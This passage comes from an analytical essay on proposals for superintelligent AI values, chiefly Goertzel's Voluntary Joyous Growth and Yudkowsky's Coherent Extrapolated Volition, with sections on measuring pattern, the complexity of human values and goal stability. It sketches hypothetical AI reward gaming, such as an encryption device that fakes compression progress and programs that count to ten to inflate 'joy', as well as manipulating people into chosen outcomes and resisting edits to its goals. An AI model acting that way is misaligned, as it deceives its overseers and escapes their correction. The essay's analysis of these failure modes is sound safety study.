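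His main argument was that it gives people a way to recover from the programmers' mistakes. He complained that other designers each had "Four Great Moral Principles" to put into an AI, and that none of them asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. Goertzel had only three, but the complaint applies to him. His five-step plan lets people reconsider before anyone launches the AI. Afterwards, if growth turned out to be a bad value, their objections would carry some weight as choices, but nothing in the principle would let them remove growth from it. (Yudkowsky also thought that any short list would omit most of what humans care about.)

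Yudkowsky's other argument was about fairness. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. He would advise them not to rely on their present beliefs, and to include all of humanity in the calculation instead of only people who agreed with them. They would presumably give an atheist like him the same advice, so he thought he should follow it too. Goertzel's proposal to keep belief in God out of AGIs went against this advice, however good his reasons were.

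Tarleton (2010) gave a shorter version of the case in a report also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, arguing that programming in any specific moral theory raises philosophical and ethical difficulties, so developers should build a system that discovers what goals people would want on reflection.

### What extrapolation leaves open

Coherent Extrapolated Volition deals best with the objection about God. If belief in God is a factual mistake, people who knew more would give it up, and if God exists, they would have better grounds for it. An AI wouldn't have to start with the belief just because most people hold it. But some people might value a religious way of life even after learning its factual claims were false, and their wish would still count.

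Yudkowsky answered the objection about wisdom by suggesting that people ask how they would define it if they knew more and thought faster, then how that wiser self would define it, and so on. This avoids circularity because the first improvements, knowledge and speed of thought, aren't defined in terms of wisdom. By contrast, people can't find out what the invented word "flongy" means by asking how they would define it if they were flongier. Yudkowsky's answer doesn't entirely avoid Goertzel's point, because someone still has to decide that knowledge and speed of thought are the right improvements to start with, but that choice is much less controversial than a view about God.

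The problem of combining wishes mostly remains. Yudkowsky thought wishes would agree more than people expect, because hatreds tend to cancel out while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate one another, for example, want opposite things. He also insisted that the AI must not force an agreement that doesn't exist. But he accepted that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final results, each best by its own criterion. He was content with this as long as the result was a good place to live.

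He would have allowed programmers about three attempts, to stop them from trying definitions until they liked the answer. Choosing among three outcomes would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. Even one bit would be enough to choose between a future with humans and one without.

The most serious difficulty is that humanity might not want anything good. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of people would care about niceness even after extrapolation. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since this wouldn't harm any of the voters. They might also exclude the 20% from later decisions. He took this possibility seriously but refused to prevent it with a list of rights, because he thought that would amount to the programmers taking over the world. At most, a "Last Judge" might review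 the predicted outcome and decide whether to switch the AI off, but could not change its course.

Voluntary Joyous Growth does better here because it would count the joy and choices of the tortured minds from the moment they existed, no matter who had voted for the torture. Yudkowsky's procedure starts with existing humans and lets them decide whether anyone else, including chimpanzees, matters. Goertzel could fairly object that this gives one species too much authority, though Yudkowsky could reply that Goertzel's alternative gives that authority to Goertzel, who chose its values.

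He also left a practical problem unsolved and told readers to ask him about it again in a year. An AI that predicted people in enough detail might create simulated people who were conscious, but less detailed predictions might be biased.

### Positive experience alone

Metaqualia's position was much simpler. The essay presents Metaqualia as one of the futurists less concerned with the future of human life or humaneness. In the email of 2 February, Goertzel credited "abundance of positive qualia" to someone he called Curzio, who may have been Metaqualia. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of coffee or the pain of a burn.

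The case for the view is that suffering is bad for whoever feels it, and pleasure is good, regardless of religion, culture or species. Growth and choice seem to matter largely because of how they affect experience. If nobody in a universe of new patterns could feel anything, it would be hard to say who benefited from it. The view also avoids a problem Yudkowsky found in Hibbard's plan to train AI on signs of human happiness, which is that tiny smiling mannequins could satisfy the plan. Mannequins have no qualia, so under this view they would add no value.

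Goertzel objected with the example of a universal orgasm, which he described in the email as "single, mindless, endless". But "mindless" makes the objection look stronger than it is. If pleasure requires a mind to feel it, a mindless universe contains no positive qualia, and the principle would rule it out. Metaqualia would have to defend only a universe with minds that feel immense pleasure and do nothing else. Many people would still recoil from that, but a hedonist can reply that they recoil because they imagine being bored, which those minds wouldn't be.

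In the same email, Goertzel suggested that people could add freedom and diversity to Joyous Growth. Freedom became the third value, choice, but he left out diversity, which would have helped rule out a universe filled with copies of one ecstatic mind.

### Rules that will be accepted

Smigrodzki's proposal began with a question from Goertzel about how to judge an entire ethical system. In *Ethical theories*, posted to SL4 on 31 January, Goertzel (2004) wanted tests for ethics similar to those the philosopher Imre Lakatos applied to science. Lakatos judged whole research programmes, for instance by whether they made surprising predictions that came true. One candidate test for ethics came from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in Goertzel's account held that most people living under a good system would endorse it if they could speak freely. Goertzel worried that this test underestimated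 how easily people deceive themselves and each other.

On 3 February Smigrodzki objected that people were judging ethical systems by whether they served goals such as joyous growth, when those goals were themselves expressions of desire. He wanted a test independent of anyone's desires, as in science, where he thought the overall rule was to create conjectures that come true. His equivalent for ethics, which he called "predictive ethics", was "Formulate rules which will be accepted", or, as Goertzel quoted it in the essay, "Find rules that will be accepted". Under this approach, what people will regard as right is a fact to predict, and an ethical system ranks higher if its rules gain wide and lasting acceptance.

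Smigrodzki's test is attractive because people with different values could agree on it and study which rules survive without first settling which ones are good. Its weakness is that he counted the physical disappearance of a rule's followers as rejection, so a conqueror could make his laws widely and permanently accepted by killing everyone who opposed them. Smigrodzki admitted that his idea might sound like fatalism or a strange tautology.

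Goertzel thought the rule was surprisingly close to Voluntary Joyous Growth. In the essay, Goertzel derived the three values from it as follows:

1. Only a mind with a will can accept or reject a rule, so there must be a community of such minds. This gives choice.
2. A mind that can largely decide its own destiny will choose what makes it happy, so rules that the community accepts will tend to make it happy. This gives joy.
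3. Minds sometimes accept rules that are bad for them, even by their own standards, out of ignorance, stupidity or self-delusion. The community should therefore become more knowledgeable, intelligent and self-aware. This gives growth.

The only real difference Goertzel saw was that growth now took place in the minds that accept the rules, while under his own principle it could happen anywhere in the universe.

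Goertzel's derivation adds a good deal that Smigrodzki left out. A prediction that people will accept a rule is just as accurate if they accept it out of ignorance, so predictive ethics gives no reason to make them wiser. Goertzel added that reason because he cared whether the rules were good for them. The step to joy also conflicts with his defence of choice, which includes the freedom to choose unhappiness. A need for some minds with wills doesn't protect any particular minds, because obedient new ones could accept the rules instead. Goertzel suspected that he had added more than Smigrodzki would want.

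When Goertzel showed Smigrodzki the derivation, Smigrodzki responded with an even more abstract version that left out acceptance. Goertzel paraphrased it as creating goals together with rules that would achieve them. He objected that a vicious system could pass this test if it was consistent, and gave an example that he thought only psychopaths had ever adopted. He concluded that the first version had ruled such systems out because "acceptance" already contained the idea of choice. This is a good argument for valuing choice, but it also shows that he hadn't derived choice from a neutral premise.

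### Preserving what exists

Philip Sutton told Goertzel that the essay had omitted a value he considered very important, the "sustenance and preservation" of what already exists. Goertzel, who named this value Nostalgia, replied that he had left it out because it wasn't very important to him. He was attached to his family and friends, Jimi Hendrix CDs, Haruki Murakami's novels and piñon pines, but he saw no value in keeping such things for their own sake. He thought people should be free to keep them if they cared about them.

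There is a stronger case for Sutton's value than its sentimental name suggests, because destruction is often irreversible. Little is lost if an AI preserves a species or language that turns out to have no value, but if it destroys one that turns out to be valuable, nobody may be able to bring it back. This is a reason to preserve things even before anyone is attached to them, and it applies most strongly to an AI that is still learning what is valuable. Yudkowsky's rule about the cheesecakes reflects a similar caution.

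Goertzel thought growth and preservation would rarely conflict, because the universe is large and much of it probably matters to nobody. An AI could preserve the most important patterns and use the rest of the universe to make new ones. The two values would compete only in a "full" universe, where every bit of matter and energy was part of something a sentient being wanted to keep. In that case he would choose growth, though he wasn't sure the universe would ever be full.

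Conflicts would arise much sooner than this suggests, because a new AI would start on Earth, where people already care about most of the surface. It could avoid these conflicts by expanding into space first, but that would take time, and an AI that valued only growth would have no reason to wait.

Goertzel also described a stricter view, Human Preservationism, under which humans must continue to exist as humans even if they all want to become something else. He found it consistent but knew of no serious transhumanist who held it. A milder version, Cautious Developmentalism, would allow change only very cautiously. Goertzel left preservation out of his principle, but he based his fallback, the Singularity Steward, on this milder version.

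### Coherent Aggregated Volition

Six years later Goertzel, who by then called Yudkowsky a colleague at the Singularity Institute, tried to improve on Yudkowsky's method. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (Goertzel, 2010) separated the content of an AGI's goals from the problems of pursuing them rationally and keeping them stable. It proposed a way to get the content from a population's actual goals and beliefs.

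Goertzel still disliked extrapolation. He rewrote Yudkowsky's story about Fred and Steve so that Fred wants to marry Susie because, unconsciously, she reminds him of his mother. If Fred became more like the person he hopes to be, the idea would disgust him, so his extrapolated volition excludes the marriage. Goertzel would be "extremely wary" of any being that told him what he really wanted in this way and imposed it on him. He thought part of being Fred was finding out for himself that he didn't love Susie in the right way. He also pointed out that Fred might develop into many different future Freds, and that the answer could depend on how the AI averaged them.

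The story is effective, but it isn't entirely fair to Yudkowsky, who wanted an AI to set a few background rules, not manage the details of people's lives. It's also hard to imagine all of humanity agreeing strongly about Fred's marriage. Goertzel's more ordinary definition of volition, roughly what a person chooses, has a drawback too, since he accepted that it makes killing Steve part of Fred's volition.

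Goertzel's method uses a "gobs", short for goal and belief set. Goals and beliefs go together because what someone means by a goal often depends on what they believe. A computer would search for a gobs that scores well on four criteria:

- logical consistency
- compactness, meaning that a short description is enough to specify it
- average similarity to the gobses that people actually hold
- the amount of evidence for its beliefs

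The similarity requirement keeps the result close to existing people. Goertzel had found in experiments with a reasoning program that repairing inconsistent beliefs one at a time could end very far from the original set, even when a consistent set was close by. He suspected that extrapolation could go wrong in much the same way. His method would search directly for a consistent set near the ones people hold, and update the result as people changed.

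It also brings back his own objections from 2004. Suppose eight people in ten believe in God, so a gobs with that belief scores 0.8 for similarity and one without it scores 0.2. Suppose the chosen measure of evidence gives them 0.3 and 0.6 respectively, and they are otherwise equal. If both criteria have a weight of 1, the gobs with the belief wins by 1.1 to 0.8. It loses only if evidence has more than twice the weight of similarity. Whether the AGI believes in God therefore depends on how someone combines the scores, and a religious majority has a good chance of prevailing.

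In 2004 Goertzel treated this kind of dependence as a difficulty for Humane AI. By 2010 he called the many adjustable settings "a feature not a bug", because different groups could use them to produce a family of human-friendly goal systems. He suspected that Yudkowsky's method would have as many settings if anyone specified it precisely. He is probably right, in which case the dependence isn't a reason to prefer either method.

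In a follow-up post two days later, Goertzel (2010) described his method as more modest and more feasible than Yudkowsky's. He thought researchers could already test a simple version on software agents with explicit goals and beliefs. A version for all of humanity, he thought, might be possible within a few decades, once scientists had learned to scan brains safely. He admitted that his method would keep more of humanity's bad qualities than extrapolation would. It also includes no deep reflection, although he suggested counting only the goals and beliefs that people show in a reflective mood, to exclude those of people in a rage.

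The biggest change is that joy, growth and choice are not among the criteria. They would guide the AGI only to the extent that the population already valued them. In 2004 Goertzel had argued that an AGI should begin with those values instead of current human ethics, and in 2010 he was also promoting them in his cosmist manifesto. Under his new method, people's choices count for more, which means they can choose values different from his. This remained true after he renamed the method Coherent Blended Volition. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he introduced the name because readers had confused aggregation with averaging.

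## Can growth, joy and choice be defined well enough to guide an AI?

An AI using Coherent Aggregated Volition would take its goals from people, so its builders wouldn't have to define those goals in advance. An AI following Voluntary Joyous Growth would have to maximise growth, joy and choice, so it would need a way to tell when there is more of each. One objection is that the three words are too vague for this. Another is that any short definition would leave out most of what people care about.

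Goertzel himself raised the problem of vagueness in his February 2004 essay, writing that the definition of happiness "poses a serious problem" and that choice was "just as much a can of worms". He defined only growth there, and for choice he referred readers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves*. His later postscript on defining all three values appears in *Essays*, an index of his online writings. His 2006 book and his cosmist manifesto also contain definitions.

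| Value | 2004 essay | 2006 book | 2010 manifesto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | More patterns in the universe, and more complex ones | The creation of more and more pattern | New patterns made out of old ones |
| Joy | Left for future minds to work out | A response to achieving goals that overwhelms the whole system | The feeling of increasing unity, togetherness and order |
| Choice | Beings deciding their own destiny | Guiding actions by modelling several possible futures | Individuals making decisions with their own intentions |

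These differences would affect what an AI does. Suppose it burns a library and prints a larger collection of unrelated books. By the 2004 definition, this is growth if the new books contain more pattern than the old. Goertzel added in the manifesto's chapter *Joy, Growth and Choice* that growth involves continuity, with old patterns "expanded and improved", so burning the library probably wouldn't count. But someone then has to decide what an improvement is, which can't be done by counting patterns.

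### A formula for pattern

Growth is the easiest of the three to make precise, because Goertzel had a mathematical definition of pattern. In an appendix to the 2006 book, Goertzel measured how strong a pattern is, which he called its intensity, as follows:

intensity = [1 − *d* / *c*(*e*)] × [(*c*(*e*) − *c*(*p*)) / *c*(*e*)]

Here *e* is the thing that contains the pattern, and *p* is a process, such as a computer program, that produces *e* or something like it. The complexity of each is *c*, which for a string of ones and zeros is its length. The distance *d* is how far the output of *p* is from *e*. The first bracket measures accuracy and the second measures compression. If the result is negative, the intensity is zero.

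If a 100-bit program produces a 1,000-bit string exactly, there is no error, so the first bracket is 1. The second is (1,000 − 100) / 1,000, so the intensity is 0.9. If a 60-bit program produces a similar string with 100 bits wrong, and each wrong bit adds 1 to the distance, its intensity is 0.9 × 0.94, or about 0.85. The shorter program compresses more, but the longer one is the stronger pattern because it makes no mistakes. A program that stores the whole string and prints it is at least as long as the string, so its intensity is zero.

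The formula can give pure noise a high score because it counts approximate matches as well as exact ones. Requiring an exact match should exclude noise, because a string of 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no much shorter program that reproduces it exactly. But a program that prints 1,000 zeros might need only 20 bits, and it would match about half of the tosses. Its intensity would be 0.5 × 0.98, or 0.49.

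Goertzel's definition can exclude noise, but only if the builders choose a suitable scale for the distance. The scale sets how much accuracy matters compared with compactness. If each wrong bit adds 2 to the distance instead of 1, the program that prints zeros has a distance of about 1,000 from the coin tosses, and its intensity drops to roughly zero. The exact 100-bit program still scores 0.9.

The formula as printed also contains a slip. If a program is 2,000 bits long and gets all 1,000 bits wrong, both brackets equal −1 with the doubled distance, and multiplying them gives an intensity of 1, the highest possible score. Setting negative brackets to zero fixes this. Goertzel also made an arithmetic slip in his example. He gave an intensity of 0.8 to a 200-bit program that prints "100" a thousand times, but he counted the string as 1,000 bits when it has 3,000. The correct intensity is about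 0.93. Neither slip affects the idea behind the formula.

### From one pattern to growth

Growth has to depend on the total amount of pattern in something, which Goertzel called its structural complexity, rather than on the intensity of a single pattern. A string of 1,000 zeros has a pattern with an intensity of 0.98, so an AI that looked only for intense patterns would prefer the zeros to almost anything more interesting.

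He found this total hard to define because patterns overlap. His example is the drawing that looks like either an old woman or a young one. Suppose the young woman is a pattern with an intensity of 0.5 and the old woman is one with an intensity of 0.6. Adding them gives 1.1, but this double-counts whatever the two faces share. Goertzel would start with one face, add only what the other contributes beyond it, and then repeat this in the opposite order. If each face adds 0.3 to the other, the totals are 0.8 and 0.9. The structural complexity is their average, 0.85.

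A real picture contains far more than two patterns, and no program can find all of them in every case. Goertzel suggested searching a limited class of patterns and estimating the total from random samples. This is reasonable for comparing two pictures but riskier as a goal, because an AI trying to get the highest estimate would tend to find things whose estimates are too high.

The estimate also depends on how the builders measure a program's complexity. Goertzel listed three considerations: the program's length, how long it takes to run, and how hard it is to find. He didn't think there was one correct way to combine them, and how hard a program is to find depends on who is looking. He also preferred a second definition of pattern, based on probability, that wasn't mathematically equivalent to the first. Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, had already warned that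 putting these ideas into mathematics involved "a number of arbitrary decisions", and he wasn't sure how much the mathematics added.

Some of this dependence on the observer is unavoidable. As Goertzel pointed out, someone who knows mathematics sees a pattern in 1, 2, 4, 8, but a young child may not. An AI with a very different sense of simplicity from ours would perceive different things as growing, joyful and free. His solution was to make sure that the AI finds simple whatever humans do, while letting it find other things simple too.

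That would let the AI recognise growth where humans do, but it wouldn't make the AI prefer that kind of growth. If it also saw growth in vastly more places where humans see only noise, human music and science might make up a tiny share of all the growth it recognised.

### Patterns that nobody enjoys

Even a perfect measure of pattern wouldn't show whether anyone benefits from it. A machine in an empty galaxy could print new wallpaper designs forever. If each design were regular enough to have a short description and differed from the earlier ones, the total amount of pattern would keep rising, even though nobody would ever see the wallpaper.

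Goertzel's reply to this drew on his theory of consciousness. He believed that more intense patterns go with more intense experiences, so the universe "becomes more aware" as patterns multiply. If he was right, the wallpaper galaxy would have some experience. But an intense experience can be a terrible one. The patterns in a brain with a migraine may be just as intense as those in a brain enjoying a symphony. An AI would therefore have to measure joy separately from growth.

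Under the 2006 definition, a system feels joy when it achieves its goals and is overwhelmed by its reaction to that success. The definition fits much of human life, but it is very easy to satisfy. A programmer could write a simple program whose only goal is to count to ten, and make its entire system react each time it succeeds, which could be thousands of times a second. An AI that maximised joy by this definition might fill computers with such programs instead of helping people with their much harder goals.

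Goertzel also described a "spiritual joy", which comes from harmony between a system and the world around it. An AI can create harmony by improving the world until it suits people, or by altering people until they want nothing more than they have. The second will often be easier, and the definition of joy doesn't rule it out, though respect for choice might.

When Goertzel discussed Smigrodzki's proposal in 2004, he used a third idea of happiness, the state of a mind that gets to determine enough of its destiny by free choice. Anyone who could already measure choice could then measure joy more easily, but this definition doesn't allow for the freedom to choose unhappiness.

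To measure joy, an AI would need to know which systems feel anything, how good each feeling is, and how to compare feelings in very different minds. It would also need a rule for adding up joy across minds, including whether an exact copy of a happy mind doubles the total.

Researchers can partly measure human feelings by asking people about them and comparing their answers with brain activity. But in the 2006 book, Goertzel suggested that subjective experience also has aspects that can never be measured. He wondered whether a person could be happy and unhappy at once, much as an electron can pass through two slits at once. Reasoning about such states might require probabilities that aren't ordinary numbers. He admitted he had only vague intuitions to support this. If he was even partly right, an AI couldn't simply score every possible future for joy and pick the one with the highest score.

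### What counts as a choice

The 2006 definition of choice comes from a theory of free will. Goertzel imagined himself deciding whether to kiss his neighbour. While one part of his brain makes the decision, another part, which doesn't yet have the result, models a future with the kiss and one without it. When the first part reaches a decision, the second discards one of the futures. He called this "virtual multiverse modeling". It helps the brain prepare for both outcomes, and sometimes the model of a bad outcome changes the decision.

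Goertzel thought people often feel they have decided something when they haven't. In an experiment described by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated stood up in response to a command that reached only her right hemisphere. When someone asked her why, she said she wanted a soda. Her left hemisphere, which controlled speech, had produced this explanation without having received the command. An AI therefore can't rely entirely on people's reports to learn what they have chosen and why.

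This theory may be a good account of how choosing works, but it measures the ability to model possible futures rather than freedom. A prisoner planning an escape models many possible futures and may do so more thoroughly than the guards, so by this measure prison needn't reduce choice. A chess program also compares huge numbers of possible positions to decide its next move. On a literal reading, running many such programs would create an enormous amount of choice. The manifesto's version is better here because it requires individuals with intentions of their own, though an AI would still have to work out which systems have them.

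A measure closer to what people mean by choice would have to account for which options someone has, whether they understand them, and how much each decision matters. Picking a flavour of ice cream shouldn't count as much as deciding whether to go on living. The measure would also have to account for where a person's wishes came from, because an AI that predicts people well could influence them until they freely chose whatever it had planned. A simple count of satisfied choices wouldn't reveal this manipulation.

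The builders would then have to combine the three measures. Goertzel left the weights open, and in the earlier example, whether humans survived depended on them. Each weight also depends on the unit of measurement. If the builders switch from measuring growth in millions of bits to measuring it in bits, its score becomes a million times larger, and the old weight now makes growth outweigh everything else. Setting the weights means deciding how much new pattern would make up for an hour of pain or the loss of someone's freedom. Neither mathematics nor the principle provides an answer. Goertzel hoped that a broad group of people would choose the principle, and the same group would have to choose the weights, because the weights determine much of what the principle means in practice.

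### The complexity of human values

Even if the builders measured growth, joy and choice perfectly, the AI might still create a future that most people would consider a disaster, because three values may be too few.

Yudkowsky is the best-known supporter of this view. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit the details of human morals and "metamorals", the standards people use to judge and revise their morals. His *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) presented the argument at a conference of AGI researchers.

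He compared values to a telephone number. If someone dials nine of the ten digits correctly, they don't reach a person who is 90% similar to the one they wanted. An alien species might share almost all human values but be much less prone to boredom. It might then spend most of its computing power replaying a single wonderful experience, changing only the colours of a few pixels each time, and humans would see almost no value in this.

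Goertzel's formula can express the disagreement if we treat human values as an extremely long string and Voluntary Joyous Growth as a short program meant to approximate it. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that reproduces them exactly is long. A short principle that got 90% of the string right would still be a strong pattern in human values, with an intensity close to 0.9. But if values are like a telephone number, in which every digit must be right, missing the other 10% could make the result worthless.

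Arbital's *Complexity of value* supports the claim with the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that are good for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, love and friendship. The entry argues that nobody could fit the list into one page of code, because many of its terms have no simple definition that separates valuable examples from worthless ones. It also concedes that this can't be definitely established without first settling what makes anything right or good. For instance, the length of the list won't persuade someone who thinks every item is good only because it brings joy.

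Voluntary Joyous Growth handles the example of the bored aliens fairly well. Replaying one experience with a few pixels changed produces hardly any new pattern, so the value of growth counts against it. The LessWrong entry warns that a badly built AGI might turn people into "blobs of perpetual orgasm", and Goertzel had added growth to avoid almost exactly that outcome.

The three values account less well for love, friendship and truth. In the universe where every mind plays video games alone, joy, growth and choice could all be high if the games were delightful and became richer every year, and if each player had chosen to stay. But the players' friends would be characters in the games, most of what the players believed about the world would be false, and no two real people would ever meet again. Many people would think this future had lost something essential that none of the three values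 measures.

Goertzel could accept this result. In 2004, he wrote of his "immense affection" for human literature, mathematics, love, families and rock bands, but thought what mattered most was the joy, growth and freedom they express. On this view, if those three things flourish in another form, the loss of friendship is sad but not a disaster. This position is consistent, and more precise definitions wouldn't refute it. But it gives people who value friendship for its own sake a reason to reject the principle, however well an AI can measure joy, growth and choice.

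In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues against an imaginary speaker who calls human values "provincial" and would be happy with a galaxy full of agents who are nothing like humans, as long as they find value in their own goals. He didn't write these arguments as replies to Goertzel, but they apply to Goertzel's proposal because it too sought values that weren't specific to humans. Yudkowsky also said he would welcome a strange future that nobody alive today could understand. He disagreed with the speaker about how to get one, because he expected most goals that didn't descend from human values to produce something dull.

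### Schmidhuber's compression goal

Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to a proposal much closer to Goertzel's idea of growth. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that the best and most moral goal for an AI was to keep improving its compression of the data from its senses. He expected this goal to lead the AI to do science and create art. For example, discovering the law of gravity compresses long tables of planetary positions into a few equations.

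In the question period, Yudkowsky described an easier way to achieve the goal. The AI could build a device that takes a very regular stream of data, such as a million zeros, and encrypts it with a random secret key. Without the key, the stream looks like noise, and the AI has to store all million bits. The device then reveals the key, which might be 256 bits long, and the AI can replace the stream with the key and a short decoding program, saving nearly a million bits. The device picks another key and starts again. By Schmidhuber's measure, each round counts as a major discovery, even though the AI has learned nothing about the world.

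This criticism was aimed at Schmidhuber, and it only partly applies to Goertzel. Under the basic formula for pattern, a short program for the encrypted stream exists from the beginning, whether or not the AI knows the key, so revealing the key creates no new pattern. But Goertzel also defined patterns relative to what a particular system already knows, and by that definition a new pattern appears when the AI learns the key. His AI design, Novamente, was more exposed to the problem than the principle was. One of its high-level goals was to maximise the pattern inside the system, which it could do by filling its memory with elaborate but useless structures.

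Requiring joy and choice may not prevent this. A device that encrypts zeros has neither, but under the 2006 definitions the AI that builds it could have both. If the AI's goal is to find new patterns, it succeeds every time the device reveals a key, so it may be full of joy. It also has choice, because it models several possible futures when it decides which device to build next. A single AI surrounded by such devices could score well on growth, joy and choice without any help from humans. The best protection is the 2004 idea of choice, which also counts other beings' decisions about their own lives, but the later definition replaced it with something easier to describe mathematically.

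### How much precision does a principle need?

A short list of values might work better than these examples suggest. The post *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile mainly when someone is trying to define them. Once human values are fully defined, an AI could pursue them alongside a very different goal and still produce a good world, as long as satisfying them takes few resources compared with its other goal. If Goertzel's value of choice were fully defined, for example, an AI could give people what they chose and still have most of the universe left for growth. But by the same argument, the main danger is in defining the values, and Goertzel's definitions are the weakest part of his proposal.

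Another contributor to the same discussion pointed out that a world can produce plenty of something without trying to maximise it. No one runs the modern economy to produce carbon dioxide, yet it produces a great deal. In the same way, friendship and knowledge might flourish as by-products of joy, growth and choice. Goertzel used similar reasoning when he left compassion and the self off his list. The example isn't entirely reassuring, because most people would like less carbon dioxide. An AI that pursued the three values might also produce many other things in large quantities, only some of them good.

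Goertzel's main reply is that an AI doesn't need finished definitions, because it can work out what happiness is before maximising it. In the 2006 book, he added that definitions are of limited use for passing an ethic on to another mind. He thought examples mattered more, and that exploring situations together and working through real-life ethical problems mattered most. Most children learn fairness this way, through hundreds of small disputes over toys and turns, usually without ever hearing a definition.

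This answers the charge of vagueness well, but it gives up much of the simplicity that made the three-word principle attractive, because most of its meaning now comes from the teaching. An AI investigating happiness can discover what happens in the brain when people achieve goals, feel at one with the world or eat chocolate, but it can't discover which of these counts as "joy" without some standard for a correct answer. If that standard comes from human examples and corrections, the AI is inheriting human values in detail, as Yudkowsky said it must.

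Precision also matters less if a principle is only for judging whole ethical systems, as Goertzel intended. He took this approach from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper told scientists to look for conjectures with more empirical content than earlier ones, meaning roughly that they rule out more possible observations. This rule doesn't determine whether any particular theory is true. Scientists have also often misjudged how much content a theory had, and Goertzel suggested adding to the rule that a community of increasingly intelligent and self-aware minds should judge this. Physics has made enormous progress without an agreed way to measure empirical content, so perhaps ethics can progress without an agreed way to measure joy.

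The comparison is helpful, but scientists can check their theories against observations, and an AI following this principle might lack a similar check. Anyone can see that a theory has failed when it predicts an eclipse on the wrong day. An AI that misunderstood joy could fill a galaxy with programs that count to ten and measure the result as a great success. Only people who understood joy better could correct it, and it would have to trust them over its own results.

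Judging only whole systems makes such correction harder. Suppose an AI's ethical system produces a century of joy, growth and choice, and then one decision that ruins the lives of a million people. By Goertzel's standard, those people couldn't reject the system because of that decision alone, since it might still be moving towards the principle overall. This standard is fair for comparing the ethics of human societies, all of which have done terrible things. It is less acceptable for a superintelligent AI, because a single decision could affect everyone and might be irreversible.

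Whether the definitions are good enough therefore depends on how the AI uses them. In 2004 Goertzel wrote "maximize", but by 2006 he wanted an ethical system to balance the three values. An AI that tried to keep all three reasonably high, and changed course when people objected, could probably manage with rough definitions, as people do. But an AI that maximized each value would seek out extreme cases, such as the wallpaper galaxy and the warehouse of chess programs, where the definitions differ most from what Goertzel meant.

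## Would abstract values survive an AI's rewriting of itself?

Goertzel's main technical argument for joy, growth and choice was that the more abstract a principle is, the more likely it is to survive as an AI repeatedly rewrites its own program. In the February 2004 essay, he gave "Don't eat yellow snow" and "Don't kill humans" as examples of rules too specific to have much chance of surviving. He expected humaneness to be lost too, because he saw it as a "big messy habit-network". He called his view a strong feeling, and bet that experiments on simple self-modifying AIs would support it.

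If Goertzel was right, abstraction would protect bad values as well as good ones. He thought an AI given a lust for power would probably keep it through many rewrites, because a lust for power is also simple and abstract.

### Abstract concepts on top

The intuition came from a theory of mind that Goertzel developed in the 1990s. In the May 2002 essay, he described the mind as a "dual network", a hierarchy of concepts combined with a web of other links between them (Goertzel, 2002). More abstract concepts sit higher in the hierarchy and tend to control the ones below. For example, the part of a mind that deals with animals in general would have a lot of control over the parts that deal with dogs and cats. Values would follow the same order, with "value life" above "value human life", and both above a rule about capital punishment.

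Goertzel believed that complex systems tend to develop this structure, so an AI that started with a different one would eventually reorganise itself. For this reason he objected to Friendly AI, which by his account put a concrete value, being good to humans, above more general ones. He thought this was "virtually guaranteeing a total upheaval" of the AI's values. He thought an AI that started with abstract values on top had a better chance of keeping them, but he offered no guarantee.

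Goertzel acknowledged that the dual network was only a hypothesis, and his own account of human values doesn't fit it well. He wrote that humans value human life strongly and life in general much less, although life in general is the more abstract idea. He also listed protecting children and valuing oneself among the basic human values, and traced both to evolution. An engineered AI needn't share that history. Humans are still evidence that a mind can have fairly concrete values at the top and keep them, though their example doesn't establish whether such values would last in a mind that could redesign itself.

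### Easy and Hard values

The 2002 essay also divides values by how easily programmers could build them into an AI. An AI can recognise "Easy" values, such as diversity and the creation of new patterns, using mathematics alone. "Hard" values, such as life and the happiness of others, require concepts that a young AI doesn't have. Goertzel expected Easy values to drift least, followed by Hard values, then rules like "be good to humans", and finally narrower rules, such as one against abortion.

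Growth is therefore Easy and joy is Hard. Goertzel's team could easily make a component of Novamente called a PleasureNode respond to new patterns, but not to human happiness, because the system had no way to recognise a happy human. People are born with brain circuits that help them read faces. An AI without anything similar might become superhumanly good at mathematics and astronomy without ever learning to tell whether someone was happy.

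Waiting until the AI had its own concept of happiness would create another problem, because its mind might by then be so complicated that linking the concept to pleasure would change the concept. Goertzel also expected the AI's later changes to itself to undo this kind of tinkering. He preferred to have teachers increase the AI's pleasure when it was around happy people. Even so, he gave the Hard values only "a prayer of survival".

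Choice seems Hard for the same reason as joy: an AI has to recognise other minds and understand what they want before it can respect their decisions. Under the 2002 ordering, an AI would therefore be more likely to keep growth than joy or choice, which is a serious problem for the 2004 claim that all three values would probably last. Keeping only growth could be worse for humans than if the AI lost all three values, because it would have a use for humans' matter and energy and no reason to leave them alone.

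The division also casts doubt on whether abstraction is what matters. Goertzel included an AI's own health among the things that are easy to define, but wrote that health isn't a very abstract notion. Happiness seems at least as abstract as health, yet it is Hard. A program can measure all the Easy values. It can also measure the percentage of oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere, and keeping that at 21% is a very concrete goal. If measurable values last longest, builders should look for precise values, whether or not they are abstract.

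### Why a concrete goal might last

Yudkowsky thought a concrete goal could last because an AI would judge each rewrite by the goals it already had. Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher, made a more general version of this argument in 2008. Suppose an AI's only goal is to look after one particular garden, and it considers an edit that would make it much cleverer but also make it prefer car parks. It predicts that its edited self would pave over the garden. That would be a bad result by its present goal, so it rejects the edit and looks for another way to become cleverer. Its goal is very concrete, but it has as much reason to keep that goal as it would a goal of growth.

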